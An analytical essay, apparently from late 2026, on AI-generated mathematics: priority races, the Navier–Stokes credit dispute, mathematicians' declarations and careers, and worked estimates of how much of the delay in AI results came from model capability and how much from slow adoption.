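Three new records appeared in about a week after twelve years without one, but the race may have sped mathematics up less than this suggests. The hurry brought Stadlmann's preprint forward, though by how much is unclear, and her readers received a weaker bound than her method allows. Axiom's improvement came so quickly because she had made her ideas public, so it gives no reason to think that the company's system could have produced 212 a year earlier. If mathematicians in her position keep their methods secret until they have found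 the best bounds they can, similar improvements will take much longer to appear.

Mathematicians who take their time writing up a proof can lose priority. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shared his work with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. He had not finished writing it up, and Ravi Vakil made the draft public hours after Alpöge released his proof, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Mathematicians are still checking the draft. If it is correct, Masullo will have lost priority on the Riemann hypothesis because he took the time to write carefully.

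### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The most bitter argument about credit began on 1 September, when people at OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had worked for almost a year on equations closely related to Navier–Stokes, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had made their breakthrough on 15 August. After hearing the rumour, OpenAI put its own unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems, and the model produced a proof for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI then contacted the pair to offer a simultaneous release and learned that they had solved a different problem. Their result was about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, with an outside force acting on it.

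What happened in the private conversations is disputed. The table draws on OpenAI's own statement, Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, and a second post by Willison (2026). Sébastien Bubeck is the OpenAI researcher who spoke to Buckmaster.

| Point in dispute | Buckmaster | Bubeck and OpenAI |
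|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Bubeck twice asserted that he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. | Bubeck never asked to remove Alpöge from his own work. He thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof, which Buckmaster could have rewritten as lead author. |
| "Why would you ruin your career?" | Bubeck said this as a threat, when Buckmaster spoke of going public. | Bubeck apologises for "this extremely poor choice of words" and says he took it back at once. |
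| Human help for the model | The claim of "very little human input" was untrue. | The team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not contribute meaningfully to the mathematics. |
| The pair's drafts in Codex | He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them and got no answer. | Nobody accessed specific user data, but OpenAI "cannot rule out" that de-identified data helped to improve its models. |

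Bubeck also says that he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic because the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Bubeck and said the company had offered to let the pair publish first and to suggest that they receive the prize. Buckmaster declined the offers. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize.

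Neither account has been independently tested. The Next Web says it would help to know which Codex plans the pair used and whether OpenAI could train on data from those plans, and to see the logs of OpenAI's agents.

Both sides agree that the rumour came before OpenAI's effort, and Altman confirmed that it prompted the effort. Willison estimates that the words the model produced across all the problems would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. He suggests that merely knowing an unpublished solution exists may now lead someone to spend millions to publish first. He also describes the pair's own release as hasty. Competition for credit so brought out two sets of results sooner, but in a form that other mathematicians will need longer to absorb. Understanding AI reports that on 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's.

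The unresolved question about Codex could itself delay adoption. Mathematicians who believe that their drafts may help a competitor's model have a reason to keep their best ideas out of the most capable tools, whether or not the belief is true.

### Careers and motivation

Of the 266 early-career mathematicians who answered, 69.9% said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The question did not mention AI or ask how much less likely they had become. Respondents were probably thinking of AI, since the survey was about it, but some may also have had the ordinary shortage of jobs in mind. One respondent told Brandenberger and colleagues that an administrator could choose between buying $2,000 of computing for a professor and hiring a postdoc at $40,000 a year. The respondent had no faith that the administrator would choose correctly.

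Bumiller's *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* reports that Tao said in October that the rush was hurting young mathematicians, who may lose years of work. Established mathematicians feel it too. Timothy Gowers reports that GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on, and The Decoder quotes him as finding this "not particularly pleasant".

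Discouragement does not always slow research. One survey respondent spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI immediately found a much shorter one. The respondent was upset but began to use AI more, and now concentrates on concepts instead of proving technical lemmas by hand. The larger risk to output comes later, if many of the 186 leave the profession and fewer people can pose questions and check answers.

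### What mathematicians have proposed

The main collective statement is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2 June 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. It begins from the premise that "mathematicians have a choice about whether and how to adopt artificial intelligence", as quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, and does not tell them to stop using AI. Its eleven recommendations for individual researchers include disclosing the tools they use, taking responsibility for correctness, attributing ideas properly, helping with reviewing, and choosing tools carefully. The Next Web reports that the declaration also warns policymakers against industry hype and calls for public oversight and public computing infrastructure.

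Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who endorsed the declaration, goes further in his own work by thinking about his mathematical ideas without AI. According to IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, he compares such ideas to children who must grow over years. He sees human understanding as the goal of research.

Another declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, annoyed some of the young mathematicians it was partly meant to help. One respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues called it Luddite and thought the people who wrote it should have been reading the Navier–Stokes proof. A second respondent complained that such declarations do nothing to ease the next generation's anxiety.

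OpenAI also said that the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an outside panel based at the Institute for Advanced Study, had advised it, and that the panel's recommendations had informed how it released its October manuscripts. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, reports this statement in Information Age (2026). The statement does not show that the group approved of the release. Lee's senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as an editor, he would have thrown it away.

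Harvard CMSA has the most detailed proposals on credit. Its October summit recommended that mathematicians stop placing primary value on the first proof of a result, particularly if AI tools can produce it easily. It also recommended credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics, and for independent proofs and partial progress even when they overlap with an AI result. Under its proposals, job applications might include explanatory videos, and large groups could list each member's contribution, as laboratory scientists do. Otherwise, every author should understand the paper in detail.

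Other mathematicians want faster uptake. Abhishek Saha expects colleagues who adapt soon to find "boundless possibilities", and compares the holdouts to John Henry, the American folk hero who worked himself to death competing with a steam drill. In April 2026 a team at Carnegie Mellon University solved an open problem in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. The team combined automated logic solvers, code from language models and formal verification, and declared that mathematics was entering a "golden age", The Decoder reports. In 2000 Gowers predicted such an age, with computers doing the boring parts, but thought it was unlikely to last long. One survey respondent says that taxpayers fund much of mathematics and may expect researchers to use efficient tools.

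### Which delays are worth accepting

Disclosure is easy to justify because it takes an author a few minutes and delays nothing. Requiring authors to understand what they publish takes longer, but it can save time overall. One respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues lost several weeks on a project because a relevant AI-generated paper was unreadable and none of its human authors could clarify it. Suppose that authors spend three weeks making a proof clear, as Harlev and his advisor did, and that this saves each reader one week. The profession then gains time if at least four people read the preprint, and loses three weeks if nobody does.

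Scholze's choice delays only his own results, as long as other people remain free to ask a model the same questions. A rule requiring everyone to make the same choice would delay more results, but the Leiden Declaration does not propose one.

The convention of rewarding the first proof is harder to defend. It encourages people to publish before they are ready and to hide their plans. The secrecy harms output more, because it keeps good questions from people who might answer them. Weakening the convention, as the Harvard summit proposes, would make losing a race less damaging. It would also lower the reward for trying a model on an open problem, so some easy results might arrive later. Crediting explanation instead may not make up for this, since one respondent finds it hard to imagine anyone funding such work on a large scale.

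Changing how academia gives credit would also have little effect on the AI companies. OpenAI gave up any claim to the Millennium Prize and still spent heavily to solve the problem because it wanted to show what its model could do. Even if a student's department no longer cares who was first, a company could still publish the answer to her thesis problem, so she may still keep the problem secret.

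## Dividing the delay: two worked examples

Two episodes have enough public dates for us to divide the delay into steps. In the winter of 2025–26, people used AI to solve a series of Erdős problems, and in October 2026 OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. Anyone could pay to use the models behind most of the winter solutions, but nobody outside OpenAI could use the model behind the manuscripts.

### The Erdős problems of winter 2025–26

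OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and promoted its Pro and Thinking versions as the best models in the world for helping scientists, so mathematicians had some reason to try them. By mid-January, 15 problems on Bloom's website had changed from "open" to "solved" since Christmas, and AI was credited in 11 of the solutions.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Model available | 11 December 2025, if GPT-5.2 was the first model able to solve these problems |
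| First asked | Unknown |
| Answer found | Unknown for most problems, mid-January 2026 at the latest |
| Checked | Unknown for most problems, mid-January 2026 at the latest |
| Public | Between Christmas and mid-January |
| Accepted | By mid-January on Bloom's website, unknown for journals |

Based on these dates, GPT-5.2 had been available for two weeks when a problem was solved at Christmas, and for five weeks when one was solved in mid-January. Checking the proof and updating the website took part of that time, so the adoption delay was shorter.

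The delay would be much longer if an earlier model could have done the same. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, more than five months before mid-January. Three searches of Bloom's list give evidence on whether GPT-5 or another model from that autumn could have solved the problems.

| Date | Who searched | Model | Problems tried | New solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke | GPT-5 | Unknown | None of the ten that Kevin Weil announced |
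| 2–9 December 2025 | Google | Aletheia | 700 | 5 |
| Christmas to mid-January | Mostly hobbyists and students | GPT-5.2 and others | Unknown | At most 11 |

The October search started when Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's website on an idle evening, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. He and Sellke used GPT-5 mainly to look for published solutions, so we can learn little from their search about how many new proofs the model could have found.

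Google's search is better evidence because it covered every problem then listed as open. Aletheia used more computing than a subscriber could buy, and it still found only five apparently new answers. If the models of early December could have solved many of the winter's problems, Aletheia would probably have solved more. But Aletheia runs on Gemini, so it might have missed problems that an OpenAI model could have solved.

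Terence Tao, who keeps a running list of AI's contributions to the Erdős problems, also wrote that the solution to problem 728 reflected a genuine increase in the tools' capability in recent months. He said AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. The people who run and use the Erdős problems website had to reconstruct what Erdős meant by the question. They found similar results with similar proofs in the literature, but not the result itself.

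His list has two weaknesses as a record of the delay. First, it can show who solved a problem and when, but people rarely report failed attempts, so we can't calculate a success rate from the 11 solutions. If users had tried 50 problems, the rate would be 22%, which would suggest that GPT-5.2 could have solved a large part of Bloom's list. If they had tried all 700, it would be 1.6%, about twice Google's. Second, Bloom's list was growing. It had 1,103 entries in October 2025, according to Sherwood News, and 1,179 a few months later, according to Scientific American.

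The other weakness is that some of the solutions may not be new. Tao noted that in most earlier cases someone had later found a solution in the literature. Of Aletheia's 13 correct answers to the intended questions, eight were already published. At that rate only about four of the 11 would be new, although more may be, because the website's users had already looked for earlier solutions. Literature search is enough to find an answer that is already published, and GPT-5 had shown that ability in October. Slow adoption therefore delayed any such solution that reached the website in January by at least two months.

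The proofs that AI found with the least help were mostly short and used standard techniques. Storyboard18 attributes AI's success to scale, which lets it try less prominent problems that may have simple solutions. Many of these problems stayed open for decades because few people had worked on them.

Some people chose not to use AI. In October 2025 van Doorn, a contributor to Bloom's website, started work on problem 1102, which Erdős had posed in 1981 about whole numbers with no repeated prime factor. Quanta Magazine reports that he thought he was still better at mathematics than AI but might not be in a year or two, so he had to finish the results now if he wanted them to be his own. In early November he posted progress made without AI, sooner than he would have if he had not expected better models.

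The gold-medal announcement of 19 July 2025, an arbitrary starting point, came 180 days before 15 January 2026. If GPT-5.2 was the first model able to solve the problems, AI lacked the ability for 145 of those days (81%), and adoption delay accounts for at most 35 (19%). If GPT-5 could already have solved them, AI lacked the ability for only 19 days, and adoption delay accounts for up to 161 (89%). Google's search and Tao's judgement both support the first division for the new proofs. Running GPT-5 on the 11 problems without internet access would test directly whether it could have solved them.

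### OpenAI's October release

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the October manuscripts came from a test OpenAI enlarged because its model had saturated existing mathematics benchmarks. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Anadolu Agency the model had attempted about 4,000 research problems. The results are grouped into 372 families, each of which can contain a main theorem, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims full solutions in 63% of the families and solutions of special cases in another 27%.

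The dates for the model and the first question are the least certain in the table, because only OpenAI knows them. The same model produced the Navier–Stokes proof of September.

| Step | October manuscripts | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Model available | Inside OpenAI by early September, exact date unknown; not on sale by 29 November | The same |
| First asked | Unknown | On or after 1 September |
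| Answer found | Unknown; more than 100 problems by late September | Exact day unknown, by 8 September |
| Checked | About 42% of main results in Lean; unknown for the rest | In Lean by 8 September |
| Public | 6 October | 8 September |
| Accepted | Not as a group by 29 November | Not by 29 November |

In September, OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. If that is right, OpenAI seems to have asked the model about open problems almost as soon as it existed.

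According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, most results followed one fixed procedure, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole test cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 per published family. That total is large for a university department but small for OpenAI. At three such attempts a day, a subscriber would need more than three and a half years to try 4,000 problems.

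OpenAI told Scientific American that it had given almost every problem to a single agent with a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology advises treating this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. The procedure matters for the ability date because a model that succeeds with one prompt is easy for a mathematician to use, while one that needs a long search with much human guidance is not.

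Most of the checking happened after publication. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two had taken from it. The folder of one withdrawn manuscript is dated 18 September. If OpenAI finished the draft then, the company had it for 18 days without finding the error, then found the error within a day of publication.

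It also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and a fix to an outdated citation. OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, a minimum because hardly anyone had read most of the others.

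Because the manuscripts rely on one another's results, an error in one can spread to others. A 62-page paper claims that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, which would settle a famous variant of Hilbert's tenth problem. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof depends on two other results from the same release, which nobody had yet confirmed. An expert who finds no mistake in those 62 pages still cannot be sure the theorem is true.

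Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Infobae reports that he found only seven relevant, with just one formally verified. This is far below the 42%, perhaps because that figure counts main results and not every companion paper. Another number theorist, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut, found even reading the list of abstracts, which is about 40 pages long, overwhelming.

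On 29 November Infobae still reported three withdrawals and Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, though it may have been repeating October's numbers. OpenAI had not published the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. It is unknown how far the checking had got by December.

### Four days on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes proof took far more computing than the average October result. The model reportedly worked for 88 hours to find it, and translating it into Lean took another 17. The total of 105 hours, a little over four days, would fit into the week between 1 September, when OpenAI heard the rumour about the Millennium problems, and 8 September, when it published.

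AI laboratories can also be slow to try their models on a problem. OpenAI had a model that could solve this one but did not try it on the problem until OpenAI heard a rumour about competitors. If the model was less than a month old, however, this delay was at most a few weeks. The delay in the months before that came from the lack of a capable model, unless an earlier model could also have found the proof with a similar amount of computing.

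The formal check came quickly, but the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hindustan Times reports that Anders Hansen, who led the team that found the mismatch, still thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution. OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. Mathematicians have therefore had a computer-checked proof since 8 September, but it is not known when they will understand it.

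### Would a laboratory have found these results sooner?

An AI company is close to a full adopter of its own models. It can use them before anyone else, can pay for thousands of attempts, and gains publicity from every famous theorem they prove. If a 2025 model could have produced hundreds of new theorems, its owner would probably have found and announced some of them. The companies announced few, so the 2025 models probably couldn't have done it. And if a company could not get these theorems from its best unreleased model, mathematicians could not have got them from the weaker models on sale, however eagerly they used them.

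This argument puts an upper limit on the adoption delay without measuring how many mathematicians used AI. It depends on the companies having looked and having disclosed what they found.

AI companies had a motive to announce results. OpenAI mistakenly announced ten Erdős solutions in October 2025, so it would hardly have hidden a large number of real ones. Google and Anthropic had also reported advances in mathematics by September 2026, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). If many theorems were missed in 2025, several competitors must all have failed to find them.

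A company may hold results back for a few weeks. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI kept the 1,147-page text private while five physicists decided what to do with it. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on Peter Woit's blog, says they released it about a month later and argues that the secrecy protected misleading claims. Delays of this length cannot explain why so few results appeared in the second half of 2025.

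A more serious objection, for which there is some evidence, is that the laboratories had not searched hard before. In February 2026 OpenAI tried its internal model on the ten First Proof problems, and in October it reported on about 4,000 problems. It enlarged the tests only after the model had saturated the existing benchmarks. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that AI improved faster than even the researchers expected, so they may not have thought to ask earlier models such hard questions.

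Comparing success rates separates the effect of trying more problems from the effect of a better model. Google's Aletheia found five new results among 700 problems in December 2025 (0.7%). Ten months later, OpenAI's model produced 372 publishable families from about 4,000 problems (9.3%). The number of results rose 74-fold because OpenAI tried 5.7 times as many problems and had a success rate 13 times as high. At the later rate, Aletheia would have found about 65 new results instead of five.

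The factor of 13 is probably too large. Google's five results had survived months of checking, while most of the 372 are still claims. If we count only the roughly 156 families with Lean proofs, the rate falls to 3.9%, and Aletheia would have needed about 27 results to match it. The two companies also tried different problems, and OpenAI may have picked ones that suit a model. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement, which shows how much the rate can depend on the problems.

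Even so, the search seems to have mattered less than the model. Adamczewski and Bloom's fixed-budget test also suggests this, since only GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. Timothy Gowers, who has tried the models on his own problems, said that AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a leading researcher within a year, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

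The argument is strongest for 2026. OpenAI said in its August announcement that it still tests its models on open research problems during development, and the unit distance disproof in May came from such a test. Before 2026, the main evidence of a thorough search is Google's week-long search in December. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many open problems its models attempted between July and December 2025, so unused ability could have gone unnoticed there for some months.

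Some later results, perhaps including the one on non-sofic groups, may also have been within reach of public models for a shorter time. Thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens for the ten August results would cost roughly $2,000 in total, while Willison (2026) understood the figure as a limit for each problem. Either way, testing the previous model on the same problems would have cost OpenAI very little.

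The argument is also limited because mathematicians can ask questions that a laboratory would not think of. Days before OpenAI's release, Meta said that its model Muse Spark had helped mathematicians write six papers that solve five open problems, in fields such as probability and differential equations. The mathematicians used an ordinary chat window, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). A laboratory that runs a model alone on a list of known problems will miss results like these, so the lack of a result from the laboratory is only weak evidence that a specialist working with the same model could not have found one.

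This limit may be weakening. Infobae reports that several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October release, because those questions were so specialised. They suspect the model chose them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

Researchers could test the whole argument by giving an older model, such as GPT-5.5 Pro, the problems behind the 372 families. At about $12 an attempt, the price of a First Proof lemma with GPT-5.5 Pro, one attempt at each would cost roughly $4,500. Researchers could start with the 156 or so families that have formal statements, because Lean could check any proof the model wrote in it. The model would have to work without internet access or hints about the answers. If GPT-5.5 Pro solved 40 of the problems, adoption could have delayed those results by up to 166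 days, from the model's release on 23 April to 6 October. If it solved only one or two, its lack of ability would explain nearly all of the delay.

### Preprints, checked results and absorbed results

The division also depends on which output counts. The table applies the three meanings to both cases.

| Output | Winter Erdős problems | October release |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint or public solution | 15 by mid-January, 11 with AI | 719 manuscripts after the three withdrawals |
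| Checked result | Up to 15, fewer if earlier solutions turn up | About 156 main results with a Lean proof |
| Absorbed result | Probably most, since the proofs are mostly short | Unknown, probably few |

The choice makes little difference for the winter problems. Specialists could check and understand most of the proofs in days, so the delay consists mainly of the wait for a capable model and the few weeks before someone used it.

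Counting the time mathematicians take to absorb results makes a large difference for the October release. From the gold-medal announcement to 6 October 2026 was 444 days. If no earlier model could have produced the results and the new one first could on 1 September, then 409 of those days (92%) were spent waiting for a capable model. OpenAI spent the other 35 finding the answers, writing them up and preparing the release, so they were not mathematicians' adoption delay. If mathematicians take a year after publication to absorb a typical result, the total is 809 days. The wait for a capable model is then 51% of the total, and most of the rest is the year mathematicians spend absorbing the result.

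A checked result falls between these two. For the families with a Lean proof, the machine check was complete on the day of release, though Leech and colleagues noted four days later that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. For the other 58%, the wait depends on how much time experts have to check the proofs. According to Infobae, Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. A smaller first batch would have saved experts some wasted hours but delayed the remaining results.

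Public models offer limited help to an expert who has to check the rest. In Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, Melissa Lee writes that she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its answer described at least one prominent result as a serious hallucination. The proof might be wrong, or the older model might be unable to check it, and an expert would have to read the proof to find out.

Mathematicians sometimes use a result before they fully understand it. The October theorem on the Riemann zeta function, which excludes zeros with real part above 7/8, went from preprint to use in days. Its formal statement is only nine lines long, and Leech and colleagues report that someone outside OpenAI had rerun the check and that a follow-up paper had already appeared.

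A stronger result replaced the October theorem after only 45 days. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released on 20 November excludes every zero off the central line, including all those the October theorem excluded. A number theorist still working through the October paper's 199 pages could learn its new sieve, a technique for counting primes, but no longer needed the theorem.
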